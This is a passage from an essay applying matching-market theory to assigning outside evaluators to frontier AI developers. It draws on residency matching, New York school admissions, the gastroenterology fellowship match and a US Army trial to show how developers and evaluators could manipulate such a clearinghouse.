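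- **Short lists.** Applicants rank about 15 of the 3,000 to 4,000 residency programmes because interviews cost time and money. An evaluator could easily rank every frontier developer.
- **Acceptability.** If developers would rather leave a place empty than admit a strict evaluator, a vacant place may not end the chain, because the evaluator looking for a place may be one that its developer refuses.
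- **Independent tastes.** Both theorems assume that proposers draw their lists independently. Evaluators talk to one another, share funders and read the same news about which model is dangerous.

A clearinghouse could shorten the lists by requiring evaluators to hold talks with a developer before ranking it. Developers would then benefit less often from truncating their own lists, but they could exclude evaluators more easily by declining to talk. Similarly, a residency programme doesn't need to leave an applicant off its list strategically if it never interviewed them.

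Even in a huge market, very popular receivers can still gain by misstating their rankings. Kojima and Pathak give an example with two popular colleges, each with a one-in-three chance of coming first on any student's list, while all the other colleges share the remaining third. The two colleges and two of the students have the same opposed preferences as X, Y, E1 and E2. With probability 1/36, the students' rankings allow one of the popular colleges to gain by truncation, however many other colleges there are. The share of colleges that can gain still goes to zero, but only because these two become a tiny fraction of the total. In AI evaluation, the very popular receivers would be the leading developers, whose models are the main reason for having the scheme. Adding dozens of small AI companies to the match would reduce the share of developers that can gain, but it wouldn't change the incentives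 of the two or three that matter most.

### Spare places and spare evaluators

A very small market may also leave almost no room for truncation if one side outnumbers the other by enough and each developer has one place. In *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017) studied markets in which everyone ranks everyone on the other side at random. With 100 on each side, about 75% of participants have more than one stable partner. Adding one participant to one side reduces this to about 15%. With 10 on one side and 11 on the other, about 14% of the smaller side have more than one stable partner, and with 10 and 20, 1.2% do.

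But which side of the market is larger matters to evaluators. Suppose a fourth developer, W, joins the three-by-three market with one place, and E1 ranks W second, after X. If X again lists only E2, E1 moves to W without applying to Y. E2 therefore stays at Y, and X's truncated list leaves it with no evaluator.

Now take W away and add a fourth evaluator, E4, who likes X best. X ranks it second, between E2 and E1, and the other developers rank it last. Everyone is honest:

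1. E1, E3 and E4 propose to X, which holds E4. E2 proposes to Y.
2. E1 moves on to Y and displaces E2.
3. E2 proposes to X and displaces E4.
4. E3 ends up at Z, and E4 is left without a place.

Earlier, X had to misstate its ranking to get this matching. With one spare evaluator, X and Y get their first choices by reporting their true rankings.

The random markets follow the same pattern, which Ashlagi and colleagues describe as the smaller side choosing from the larger. When one side has 10 participants and the other has 20, those on the smaller side get partners with an average rank of 1.3 on their lists, whichever side proposes. On the larger side, half go unmatched and the rest do little better than under random assignment. With 1,000 participants on one side and 1,001 on the other, the smaller side gets its seventh choice on average and the larger side its 145th.

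If a few dozen evaluator teams compete for ten places, developers will therefore mostly get the evaluators they want, and letting evaluators propose will hardly matter. Truncation would be rare in such a market, but only because developers would gain little from it. If there are more places than teams, evaluators will mostly get the developers they want, and developers still can't gain much by lying. Evaluators have reported more requests than they can handle at full depth, which suggests that places outnumber teams. But places with deep access are much scarcer, so teams may outnumber those, and developers decide how many to offer.

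The leading developers might do most of the choosing even if places outnumbered teams overall. Ashlagi and colleagues describe a market with 30 workers, 20 top firms and 20 middling ones, where every worker prefers any top firm to any middling one. The top firms choose from all 30 workers, and the ten workers left over then choose among the middling firms. If all evaluators would rather test any of three famous models than any other, the companies behind those models are in the same position as the top firms.

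These simulations mostly use independent tastes, and similar tastes on one side usually leave even less room for truncation. The researchers found an exception, which they call somewhat unnatural, in which a balanced market keeps many stable matchings because each participant most wants the partners that want it least. AI evaluation might fit this description, since an evaluator may be keenest to examine the company where it expects to find the most problems, and that company may be the least keen to have it. In every such case they examined, an imbalance again removed most of the multiple stable matchings.

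### Developers with several places

The results for unbalanced markets support honest reporting only where each receiver has one place. A developer with several places can sometimes gain by misreporting, even if there is just one stable matching. An example from Kojima and Pathak applies directly to developers and evaluators. Suppose there are two developers and five evaluators. The first developer has three places and ranks the evaluators A, B, C, D, E. The second has one place and ranks them C, B, A, D, E. Evaluator A wants to work at the second developer, and everyone else wants to work at the first.

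If everyone is honest, D gets its second, third and fourth choices, and the other developer gets A, D's first choice. If D instead leaves C, its third choice, off its list, C goes to the other developer, which drops A, and A then goes to D. D ends up with its first, second and fourth choices, which is better because its first choice has replaced its third.

Kojima and Pathak call this a dropping strategy. It differs from a truncation because D keeps evaluators that it ranks below C. They prove that a receiver with several places never needs a more complicated lie. A clearinghouse that looked only for suspiciously short lists would probably miss it, because D's list has four of the five names and D could say that it had a conflict of interest with the fifth.

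The separate match for thoracic surgery provides some evidence that receivers can seldom gain by misstating their rankings, even in a moderately small market. In each of the five years that Roth and Peranson examined, between 127 and 200 applicants took part and between 62 and 93 programmes submitted rankings. With applicants proposing, two programmes could have gained by truncating their rankings in 1992, two in 1993 and none in the other three years. But this market is still far larger than AI evaluation would be, and applicants could interview at only a fraction of the programmes.

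### An evaluator as the developer's accomplice

A developer can also get a better match without misstating its own ranking, if an evaluator submits a false one instead. Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020), in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, study a receiver that asks one proposer to submit a false ranking on its behalf. By the theorem, the proposer can't get a better partner by doing this, but it won't necessarily get a worse one.

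A reversed version of Gale's example of evaluators helping one another shows how this works. E3's true ranking is now Z, Y, X, and Y's is E1, E3, E2. The other rankings are unchanged. If everyone is honest, each evaluator proposes to a different developer and gets its first choice, but Y gets its third choice, E2. If full lists are compulsory, Y cannot change this alone, because only E2 proposes to it.

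So Y asks E3 to rank Y first. The submitted rankings are then the same as the honest ones in Gale's example, and E1 goes to Y, E2 to X and E3 to Z. Y gets its first choice instead of its third, and E1 and E2 each lose their favourite place because E3 lied. E3 has the same place as before.

Such lies would be hard to spot. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the best one never requires more than moving one receiver up in the accomplice's true ranking. If the accomplice keeps its partner, the resulting match is stable under everyone's true preferences, so nobody has reason to break it. Every receiver does at least as well as under the accomplice's true ranking, and no proposer does better.

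In their simulations with eight participants on each side and full lists, about 10% of receivers could gain through an accomplice who lost nothing, and about 4% could gain by reordering their own lists. These figures assume random tastes, full knowledge of everyone's rankings and a free choice of accomplice. However, a receiver does not need many proposers to choose from. With 40 participants on each side, having four to choose from was enough for a receiver to do better on average with an accomplice who lost nothing than on its own.

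An accomplice willing to accept a worse match can do more. In the original three-by-three market, Y could ask E1 to rank Y first. E1 would then be matched with Y, its second choice, instead of X. The outcome is still stable in this case, but in general an accomplice's sacrifice can leave two participants who would prefer each other to their partners. One of the two is always the accomplice, which has already agreed to accept its worse match.

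Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a receiver might persuade an accomplice with a side payment. AI developers are unusually well placed to offer an inducement, since they control access to the next model. They might not need to ask, because an evaluator might move a developer up its list as a courtesy. That evaluator might never learn which other evaluators lost a place.

Keeping rankings secret both before and after the match would help, for the same reason that a secret ballot makes votes harder to buy. Y would see that it got E1, but it could not easily tell whether E3 had submitted the ranking it promised. The clearinghouse could also let evaluators revise their rankings privately until the deadline, so that a screenshot would not prove which ranking was final. In a market with few developers, though, Y might know enough about the other rankings to work out what E3 had done.

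## New York high schools and gastroenterology: places filled outside the match

Secrecy protects only the rankings of places that are in the match. A developer can also keep a place out and fill it by private agreement before or after the match. Some New York City high schools withheld places in this way until 2003. In the late 1990s, American hospitals filled so many training posts in gastroenterology (the treatment of digestive diseases) outside the match that the match for those posts collapsed.

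### Hidden seats in New York

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2005), in *The New York City High School Match*, describe the old admissions process, which they helped the city replace. More than 90,000 students entered the public high schools each year, and each could apply to up to five of over 500 programmes. The schools saw each applicant's whole list, and some considered where the applicant had ranked them when deciding whom to accept. Schools sent offers in three rounds of letters, which weren't enough to place everyone. About 50,000 students got an offer at first, roughly 17,000 of them got several, and around 30,000 ended up at a school they hadn't listed.

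Many schools also seem to have hidden seats from the central administration so they could fill them later. In 2004 the deputy chancellor of schools told the New York Times that a school taking 100 new ninth-graders might have declared only 40 seats and filled the other 60 outside the process. Chalkbeat's *Why New York City's high school admissions process* (2015) also describes a past system that encouraged principals to admit students through back channels. The economists' report on the redesign gives no count of the hidden seats.

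The hidden seats influenced the choice of algorithm. The designers had first asked whether schools had real preferences or used admission rules only to ration places. If schools were only rationing places, the city could have used a method based solely on students' preferences. But principals who hid seats clearly cared who filled them, and principals of similar schools wanted different students, some preferring higher reading scores and others good attendance. The designers therefore wanted a stable matching, which would give schools less reason to save seats for students they preferred.

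The new system first ran in 2003–2004, with students proposing. They could list 12 programmes, schools no longer saw the lists, and nobody got more than one offer from the main match. About 3,000 students were left without any school they had chosen, down from 30,000 the year before. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the longer lists and single offers, so it is weak evidence of whether schools stopped hiding seats. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) found that the new system achieved 80% of the possible gains over sending everyone to a neighbourhood school.

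In *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth estimated that if the city had relaxed the stability requirement, about 4,300 more students, or 5.5% of the eighth-graders in the sample, could have had a school they liked better. The estimate assumes that everyone would still have taken part in the same way, which is doubtful because schools had a history of hiding seats.

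### Why some temptation remains

The designers expected a stable matching to remove the main incentives for withholding seats, but it can't remove all of them. The theorem about understated capacity in Sönmez's *Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets* (1997) applies to a developer with several places just as it does to an evaluator with several teams. Sönmez's *Can pre-arranged matches be avoided in two-sided matching markets?* (1999) similarly proves that, under any stable rule, a receiver and a proposer can sometimes both gain by privately signing with each other before the match. Kojima and Pathak note that neither problem arises when every receiver has just one place.

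Suppose developer X has two places and Y has one. Four evaluators want them, each with one team.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Y | X | – | – |
| E2, E3 and E4 | X | Y | – | – |
| X (two places) | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
| Y (one place) | E3 | E1 | E2 | E4 |

If everyone is honest, E1 proposes to Y and the others propose to X, which holds E2 and E3 and rejects E4. E4 then proposes to Y, but Y prefers E1. So X gets E2 and E3, Y gets E1, and E4 is unmatched.

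X would most like to have E1, but E1 prefers Y, and Y is happy to keep it. X can change that by declaring only one place:

1. X holds E2 and rejects E3 and E4.
2. E3 and E4 propose to Y, which takes E3 and drops E1.
3. E1 proposes to X, which takes it and drops E2.
4. E2 proposes to Y, which prefers E3.

X now has E1, Y has E3, and E2 has no place. E1, E2 and E3 all do worse than before, although they ranked honestly. X gains if it prefers E1 alone to E2 and E3 together.

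This calculation leaves the undeclared place empty, but a New York principal would have filled it. Once the match closes, E2 is free and still ranks X first, so X can take it on and end up with its two favourite evaluators. X then gains under any reasonable valuation of the pairs, because it has swapped its third choice for its first. The outcome is also stable under everyone's true preferences, and it is the matching X would have got if the developers had proposed.

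Now suppose X offers both its places openly, but signs E4 to one of them before the match. E2 and E3 then compete for the other place, E3 moves on to Y, and the same chain of rejections brings E1 to X. X ends up with E1 and E4. E4 also gains, because it gets its first choice instead of nothing. X is better off whenever E1 alone would have satisfied it, and perhaps in other cases too.

| What X does | X gets | Y gets | Left without a place |
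|---|---|---|---|
| Enters both places | E2, E3 | E1 | E4 |
| Declares one and leaves the other empty | E1 | E3 | E2, E4 |
| Declares one and fills the other after the match | E1, E2 | E3 | E4 |
| Signs E4 first and enters the other place | E1, E4 | E3 | E2 |

X would gain nothing by signing E2 or E3 early, because the match would then give it the other of the two and leave E1 at Y. X would gain by signing E4, the evaluator that both developers like least and that would otherwise have had no place. E4 would then have good reason to be grateful to X, which is a problem if its job is to find fault with X's model.

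Honest ranking is still E1's best policy in every row, given the places on offer. E1's menu contains both X and Y when X enters both its places, but only X when X enters just one, even though Y has neither withdrawn its place nor changed its ranking. X ranks the evaluators truthfully throughout, so requiring developers to submit full rankings, or checking them for lies, would not help.

If developers proposed, X would have no reason to manipulate the match in this example, but only because it would get both E1 and E2 from the start. Sönmez's theorems imply that developers could still gain from manipulation in other markets. Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2021) compared stable rules by how many participants could gain from manipulating them, counting false numbers of places as well as false rankings. Having the applicants propose leaves the most receivers able to gain, but the fewest participants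 overall. So a clearinghouse that wants a stable matching has no obviously safer rule to switch to.

A large market offers some protection against understating places, as it does against truncation, but AI evaluation would lack that protection. In simulations on the residency match's data, very few hospitals could gain by reporting fewer places than they had.

### How the gastroenterology match came apart

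American gastroenterologists train first as residents in internal medicine and then in a fellowship. Before 1986, fellowship programmes made their offers earlier each year, until they were hiring well over a year before the job began. Many made exploding offers, which expire before the candidate can hear from other programmes. An exploding offer shields a programme from competition, and its rivals respond by making their own offers even earlier. A match based on deferred acceptance ended this in 1986 and worked for a decade.

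A study published in 1996 then concluded that the country would benefit from training fewer gastroenterologists. The profession's leaders endorsed a cut of 25 to 50% in the number of fellows over five years, and the required training rose from two years to three. The number of applicants fell faster than the number of posts. Niederle and Roth (2007), in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement*, report what happened next:

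| Year | Posts advertised | Withdrawn before the match | Posts left in the match | Applicants per post left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 351 | 4% | 337 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 313 | 5% | 298 | 0.9 |
| 1997 | 254 | 16% | 213 | 1.1 |
| 1998 | 178 | 44% | 99 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 35 | 60% | 14 | – |

Gastroenterology programmes withdrew posts from the match as they filled them privately. The shortage of applicants was over by 1997, but the withdrawals continued. A programme that waits for the match while its rivals hire early has to choose from whoever is left, so each withdrawal gave the remaining programmes another reason to leave, and the match was not held in 2000.

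The algorithm was not obviously at fault, since it produced stable matchings. *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market* (Niederle and Roth, 2005) reports about a hundred markets organised this way and only a handful of failures. A shortage of applicants cannot be the whole explanation either, because the match for infectious disease specialists survived despite having fewer applicants than posts every year from 1994 to 1998.

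McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2004), in *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, suspected that the match collapsed because only programmes could see that few people were applying. Applicants had heard that posts were being cut, so they expected tough competition and were glad of any early offer.

They tested this in a laboratory with markets of six employers and seven workers. Three employers and four workers were of a high type, worth about three times as much to a partner as the others. Employers could make exploding offers in two early periods, though both sides lost points if they paired up early. Each group played 15 markets without a clearinghouse and 15 with one. They then removed two of the high-type workers and ran 15 more markets. In half the sessions everyone knew about the change, and in the other half only the employers did.

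In both cases, employers reacted by making more early offers. In the first five markets after the change, workers who knew they were scarce accepted 32% of the offers made in the second early period, compared with 55% for workers who didn't know. Among the high types, 24% of the possible pairings formed early when workers were informed and 47% when they weren't, which is close to the 52% in the same sessions before there was a clearinghouse. By the last five markets, about 80% of the high types on the scarcer side were waiting for the clearinghouse again, whether or not the workers had been told.

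Markets this small are a crude model of American medicine, but they are about the right size for frontier AI. They suggest a simple precaution, in which a clearinghouse collects the expected numbers of places and teams from both sides and publishes the totals before anyone signs. Suppose Y offers E1 a place and wants an answer by Friday. E1 would like to know how many other places are coming and how many teams will compete for them, but evaluators mostly don't know developers' release plans. The totals would help E1 judge whether it was safe to refuse.

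Niederle and Roth tracked 9,180 gastroenterologists and found that, without a match, they were much more likely to stay at the hospital where they had done their residency, or at least in the same city or state. After the match collapsed, interviews took place as much as 20 months before the job began. Programmes also interviewed at such different times that more than half had finished by the time 80% had started, so candidates could rarely compare two offers.

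Gastroenterology fellowship programmes didn't bargain with applicants even when they hired outside the match. In a survey by Niederle, Roth and the gastroenterologist Deborah Proctor, the directors of 63 programmes all said that they never adjusted an offer in response to a rival's and that their terms were not negotiable. AI evaluators already negotiate their contracts one at a time, so they may have more room to bargain than a young doctor. But an evaluator can't use developer X's better access terms to negotiate with developer Y if Y's offer expires before X makes one.

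### Letting applicants withdraw

By 2005 the numbers of posts and applicants had stabilised, and most programmes wanted the match back. Of 60 directors who answered the question, 50 said a match would be better than the existing system if most programmes adhered to it. But they didn't trust one another to stick to it. Proctor, who led the reorganisation, was answering three or four emails a day from directors worried that their competitors would cheat.

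A simple ban on early offers is hard to enforce, because only the two parties need to know about an offer. Niederle and Roth instead adapted a rule from American graduate schools. A student who accepts a graduate school's offer of funding before April 15 can withdraw that acceptance up to that date. This makes it less useful to press students for an early answer, because the student may still leave for somewhere better, and in the meantime the university can't offer the place to anyone else. In laboratory markets, Niederle and Roth found that either banning exploding offers or making early acceptances non-binding helped stop people from pairing up too soon.

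Their proposal for gastroenterology would have let applicants accept an early offer and still enter the match, listing only programmes they preferred to that offer. An applicant who matched would be released from the early offer, and one who didn't would keep the early job. The four professional societies adopted a weaker version, under which applicants must resign the early post before entering the match. Even so, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes joined the new match in June 2006, and it filled 98% of the posts on offer. The match is still running, and Becker's ASC's *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match* reports that 755 of 759 posts were filled.

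The rule may not be the only cause, since the shortage had passed and most directors wanted a match anyway. But it addressed their fear that rivals would make exploding offers. An applicant who accepted one could later change their mind, so a programme didn't have to make early offers in self-defence.

The same rule would help an evaluator that preferred X but was rushed into signing with Y, though probably less than it helped doctors. A doctor who resigns a fellowship may never deal with that hospital again, but an evaluator will want access to Y's next model. Y may also have shared confidential information by then, which gives it an argument for holding the evaluator to the contract. Under the stronger version of the rule, the evaluator would at least not risk ending up with nothing.

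Neither version of the rule would undo the deal between X and E4. The rule protects evaluators from pressure, but E4 signed without being pressured. X was its first choice, and E4 would have had no place otherwise, so it does not want to withdraw.

Doe (2025), in a dissertation on matching theory, instead models markets in which two participants already bound by a contract can act only if both agree. The dissertation gives an algorithm for finding matchings that nobody can renegotiate without breaking such a contract. This would suit a clearinghouse that had to respect confidentiality agreements, but it would also let X veto any move by an evaluator it had signed early.

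### All in or all out

A rule in the residency match restricts private agreements that both parties like. According to The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 4* (2021), a history on a physician's blog, the organisers had long feared that their own match might unravel, and they worried more after watching gastroenterology's unravel. Market Designer's *NRMP to Implement "All-In" Policy* (2011) reports that the board of the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) voted unanimously in May 2011 to require participating programmes to put all their positions in the match. Since the 2013 match, each programme has had to choose each year whether to be "all in" or "all out".

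The NRMP's current *All In Policy* also bars a programme from the match if it offers a position outside the match before registering, unless it has an exception. Under such a rule, X couldn't sign E4 privately and still use the match to get E1.

The penalty works because hospitals need the match. A residency programme that fills all its places outside the match loses its easiest route to tens of thousands of applicants. A frontier developer could telephone every serious evaluator in an afternoon, so being shut out of the match would do it little harm unless, for example, a law or a large customer required it to take part. Each departure would also matter more, because one developer is a large share of a market of four or five. Some gastroenterology directors said that even participation by "most" programmes would not give them confidence in a match.

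A developer bound by the all-in rule can still choose how many places to declare. The NRMP's rule applies to the positions a programme wants to fill, which may be fewer than the number it is accredited for, so X could declare one place and leave the other empty. The NRMP's *Possible Exceptions to the Main Match All In Policy* also lists exceptions for some military appointments and for positions that programmes create after the supplementary round for unfilled jobs. An exception for late positions makes sense for hospitals, whose staffing needs change. In an AI match, X could use it to do what New York's principals did, declaring one place, getting E1, and then creating a second place for E2.

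Running a second match for late places would not prevent this, because E2 and E4 would both propose to X, and X would choose E2. Rerunning the whole match with the extra place would send E1 back to Y and E3 back to X, but it would break contracts that those two evaluators might already have begun to carry out. The clearinghouse could forbid late places, but some useful evaluations would be lost. A better compromise might be to allow late places but let the clearinghouse choose the evaluator. X would then be less sure of getting E2, though it would still have E1.

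### Models that nobody else knows about

All of this assumes that the clearinghouse can tell when a place is missing. New York's schools belonged to the city and still hid seats from it. Accreditation sets a public maximum on a residency programme's places, but a developer has no comparable limit. Its total depends on how many models it trains, how many checkpoints of each it will show, and how many outside teams it can support at once, all of which it decides itself.

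Suppose X enters the version of a model that it plans to release and keeps an earlier checkpoint out of the match. If the all-in rule counts models, X has complied. It can then give E4 the checkpoint under a private contract, while the evaluators in the match compete for the release version. The earlier checkpoint may be the more important one to test, particularly if X's own staff have been using it for months. Counting every checkpoint would be unworkable because developers save so many. A more practical rule would count outside teams, so that any team with more access than an ordinary customer, to any version of the model, would have to come through the match. This rule would also cover contractors hired for routine testing. Developers would ask to exempt them, and E4 might then return as a contractor.

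X could also sign E4 while the model is still in training, before other evaluators know the model exists and can rank a place on it. Honest rankings would still get them the best places available to them in the match, but those would not include X's newest model. By the time X announced it, E4 would have a head start, and X could argue with some justification that bringing in another team would delay the work. Such a deal would be harder to hide if evaluators as well as developers had to report their contracts to the clearinghouse, because both would have to break the rule.

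Some early agreements are worth having, because making every developer wait for a fixed match date might leave a dangerous model untested while the company was already using it. Medicine avoids this problem because new fellows mostly start work at the same time of year. AI models are finished at irregular intervals, and a company can often change when a model is finished.

One way around this would be to match teams to developers for a year, with each team entitled to assess any model that its developer trained or used in that time. X would gain much less by concealing a model, because it would already have its evaluators when the model arrived. It could still understate how many teams it could take. Evaluators would also have to rank the developers without knowing which models they would test, much as hospitals once hired medical students two years before the students could start work.

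## The US Army officer trial: what participants know and reveal

Evaluators who had to commit to a developer for a year would want to talk to several developers before ranking them. US Army officers can talk to units in this way when they change jobs. Officers and the units with openings rank each other, and they may interview and telephone each other beforehand. In 2019 the Army let three economists test deferred acceptance in this setting. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) reports that the algorithm improved the matches somewhat, but also that there were signs that many officers and units had agreed to match with each other before it ran.

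### The trial and its results

The Army divides its officers into separate markets by rank and occupation, such as infantry captains or logistics majors. The trial covered 115 of these markets and 9,577 officers who were due to move in the summer of 2020. A lottery decided how each market would match officers to jobs. In the control markets, a career manager in the personnel office did this by hand, looking at both sides' rankings. The Army told these managers to try to match any pair that had ranked each other first.

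In the other markets, the manager first placed officers with special circumstances, such as a spouse who also serves, and then ran deferred acceptance with the officers proposing. Managers reviewed the results and changed the assignments of 5 to 10% of officers. About nine in ten of the markets that the lottery assigned to the algorithm used it, and so did about 14% of the control markets.

| Outcome | Manual matching | Change with deferred acceptance |
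|---|---|---|
| Officers with "justified envy" | 9.6% | 3.2 points lower |
| Where officers had ranked the job they got | 7.9th | 1.3 places better |
| Where units had ranked the officer they got | 2.7th | 0.4 places better |
| Still in the Army after one year | 93.4% | 1.1 points higher |
| Still in the Army after two years | 84.9% | No clear change |
| Top ratings in the first year | 48.3% | No clear change |
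| Promoted within two years | 29.6% | No clear change |

An officer has justified envy if they prefer another job to their own and its unit prefers them to the officer it got. Such officer-unit pairs make a matching unstable, and the algorithm would have eliminated them if managers had always used it and never changed its results. The improvements in officers' ranks and one-year retention are less certain, because neither stays significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes tested. Officers in the two groups reported similar satisfaction with their new assignments.

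Managers who used the algorithm also made about a third fewer changes and finished 3.4 days sooner. The algorithm helped most where the manager was new to the job, raising one-year retention by 1.9 points and promotions by 2.9 points. This last finding probably has little bearing on AI evaluation, where without a match developers would choose their own evaluators rather than have an inexperienced official choose for them.

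### Agreements to rank each other first

In both groups, about 45% of the matches joined an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first. Deferred acceptance always makes such matches, and the managers tried to make them too, so the choice of method hardly mattered for almost half the officers. These officers and units may have ranked each other first because they were well suited, which would be good news, or because they had made a deal.

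Davis and colleagues looked for deals between officers and units by studying units that advertised several identical jobs, with the same description at the same base. These units had to rank officers separately for each job. Without a deal, an officer has no reason to prefer one identical listing to another, so if the unit ranked an officer first for one of two such jobs, the officer should pick that listing about half the time. Officers picked it more than 90% of the time.

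This is strong evidence that information passed between the two sides, but not that anyone lied, since an officer loses nothing by choosing one of two identical jobs over the other. The officers might not have needed a private conversation, because the Army's website showed them which listings they had been ranked for, though not how highly.

The surveys are more direct evidence of false rankings. In a survey given when officers learned their assignments, 31% of respondents said they would have chosen a different job from the one they ranked first if the Army had guaranteed them their choice. The figure was about the same with and without the algorithm. Only 54% of officers answered this survey, but 88% answered an earlier one, in which about 16% of those in the control markets also reported a false first choice. More than half of the officers in those markets said they had moved a job up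 their list because units could see when an officer had ranked them in the top tenth of the list.

The researchers suspected that these deals had weakened the algorithm's effects. To check, they compared markets where units tended to rank few officers with markets where they ranked many, assuming that units that ranked fewer officers also talked to fewer. The algorithm raised two-year retention by 1.8 percentage points in the markets where units ranked few officers, but the estimate was slightly negative where they ranked many. The lottery did not determine how many officers units ranked, so some other difference between the markets could explain the result.

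The Army adopted deferred acceptance for all its officer markets after the trial, and the deals continued. In the 2020 market, 66% of the officers surveyed said they had altered their ranking to try to get a mutual first choice. Before the 2021 market, the Army required everyone to agree not to ask the other side about its preferences. One career manager also emailed officers urging them to submit their "TRUE preferences". That year 58% still said they had altered their rankings, and 38% said their listed first choice was not their real one. Mutual first choices were more common in both years than in the trial. The agreement did not stop officers from volunteering their preferences, and those who wanted a particular job had good reason to do so.

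### When a developer's ranking responds to an evaluator's

Some of these officers may have misunderstood the algorithm, but others may have understood their situation well. The proof of the guarantee assumes that everyone else's reports stay fixed. If a unit moves an officer up its list after hearing that the officer ranked it first, the unit's report changes, and the officer can gain by submitting a false ranking.

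Suppose evaluators E1, E2 and E3 all prefer developer X to Y and Y to Z, and each developer has one place. Every developer favours evaluators who rank it first, perhaps because it sees this as a sign of commitment or goodwill, and breaks ties in the order E1, E2, E3. If the evaluators submit their true rankings, all three propose to X, which keeps E1. E2 and E3 then propose to Y, which keeps E2, and E3 goes to Z.

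If E3 lists Y first, Y moves E3 to the top of its own ranking and holds it from the first round. When X rejects E2, E2 proposes to Y, which turns it down, and E2 ends up at Z. By lying, E3 gets its second choice instead of its third, so the rule is not strategyproof here. In the earlier cases where developers truncated their lists or withheld places, E1 got a worse place but could not have done better with a false ranking.

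E2 can protect itself by listing Y first too. Y then prefers E2 to E3, and all three evaluators end up where honest rankings would have put them. But E2 now has to lie to keep a place it would once have got by telling the truth. The rankings would also make Y look like the most popular developer, although all three evaluators preferred X. A clearinghouse that used the rankings to learn which access terms evaluators value would therefore be misled.

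In the earlier notation, the theorem compares a true ranking t with a false one r while holding the others' reports R fixed. If those reports respond to E3's ranking, E3 is comparing A(t, R(t)) with A(r, R(r)), which the theorem does not cover. It still covers the comparison of A(r, R(r)) with A(t, R(r)), the result of ranking honestly while the others respond as if E3 had submitted r. In the example, E3 gets Y this way too, because X rejects E3 and Y, believing that E3 has ranked it first, prefers E3 to E2.

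So the false ranking helps E3 only by making Y believe it is E3's true ranking.

Antler (2015), in *Two-Sided Matching with Endogenous Preferences*, studied markets in which one side's preferences depend on what the other side does. In such markets, a rule that normally produces stable matchings can lead to an unstable one. But Antler showed that a slight modification of the Gale–Shapley algorithm makes every equilibrium stable between pairs.

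### Sealed rankings and repeated dealings

A clearinghouse can hide E3's ranking from Y, as an earlier section proposed, but E3 can still tell Y about it. In a single match with sealed rankings, E3 does best to promise Y first place and then submit its true list. Y should expect this and ignore the promise, so E3 has no reason to make it. Sealing would therefore work quite well if nobody met again.

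But developers and evaluators will meet again, and Y can sometimes detect a broken promise without seeing any rankings. If Y and E3 rank each other first, deferred acceptance must match them. So if Y ranked E3 first and E3 is matched to X instead, Y knows that E3 ranked X higher and got the match it preferred. If X rejects E3, Y can't detect the broken promise, because E3 is then matched to Y anyway.

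E3 will therefore weigh the better place at X this year against Y's goodwill in later years. If Y's next model matters enough to E3, it will keep its promise to list Y first, and Y will have good reason to believe that promise. Davis and colleagues quote a doctor's message-board post that describes the same worry in medicine. A residency programme that has ranked an applicant first will notice if they go elsewhere, and it may remember when the doctor applies for a fellowship.

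Davis and colleagues expect this problem wherever the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. They suggest, more tentatively, that it may be worse in organisations smaller than the Army, where a broken promise is easier to notice. AI evaluation would be far smaller. With four or five frontier developers, an evaluator that offends one puts a large part of its future work at risk. Refusing to make promises is also risky, since a developer may take the evaluator's silence to mean that it prefers someone else.

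The match can also reveal preferences that nobody has discussed. Opitz and Schwaiger (2023), in *Reciprocal Preferences in Matching Markets*, examine markets where participants want a partner who also wants them. They prove that no rule is stable in ordinary two-sided markets of this kind, because people learn from the final matching who liked whom and then want to change partners. In school choice, when one side isn't strategic, modified versions of deferred acceptance avoid this problem.

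Fixing the developers' rankings might therefore do more to prevent private agreements than keeping the evaluators' rankings secret. Davis and colleagues think these agreements are less likely where schools rank students by lottery, test scores or distance, since flattery can't change any of these. The regulator-written rankings suggested earlier would give the same protection.

A milder option is to make developers submit their rankings before they talk to evaluators about places. E3's promise would then come too late to affect this year's match. Developers would have to judge evaluators from written applications and past work. That seems an acceptable drawback, because private conversations also give developers a good opportunity to find out who will be lenient.

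Even under this rule, evaluators could influence next year's ranking. *Strategic Performance of Deferred Acceptance in Dynamic Matching Problems* considers school systems in which a child's priority depends on earlier placements. The paper shows that students can manipulate deferred acceptance when the system runs it afresh each period, and that without a common restriction on schools' priorities, they can do so even in large markets. Similarly, if Y favours teams that have worked with it before, E3 might accept the place at Y this year to get a better one later, even if each year's match were strategyproof on its own.

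### Finding out what a place is worth

Keeping the two sides apart has a serious drawback, because the developer knows more than anyone else about what its place is worth. E1 may need to know whether the logs are complete, whether the staff will answer questions and how much compute it can use. It may have to ask about these in the same conversation where Y asks where E1 plans to rank it.

An evaluator also doesn't have time to investigate everything. Suppose E1 can always get a place at Z, worth 5 to it. A place at Y is worth 10 if Y's logs are complete and 2 if they are not, and the two cases are equally likely. If E1 does not investigate, it should rank Y first, for an average of 6. If it does, it can choose Y when the logs are complete and Z when they are not, for an average of 7.5. Investigating is worth 1.5 to E1 if Y will accept E1, and nothing otherwise.

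If the chance that Y accepts E1 is p, investigating is worth 1.5p to E1. If investigating uses resources worth 1, E1 should do it only if p is above two-thirds. To estimate p, E1 has to guess how Y will rank the evaluators and which of them will want to be matched with Y. Deferred acceptance was supposed to make this guesswork unnecessary. E1 should still rank honestly using whatever information it has, but the theorem doesn't cover the choice of what to find out.

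If Y's logs are incomplete, Y benefits from E1 not knowing, because E1 will then rank it first based on the average. Y can influence this decision by answering slowly or by insisting on a confidentiality agreement before describing anything. E1 could treat such behaviour as a bad sign, but it would learn little if every developer behaved the same way.

A clearinghouse could put the same questions to every developer and show the answers to all the evaluators. This would take less work than having several dozen teams ask separately, and it would leave fewer excuses for private talks. Some answers, particularly those about security, would be too sensitive to circulate, so a few private conversations would probably remain.

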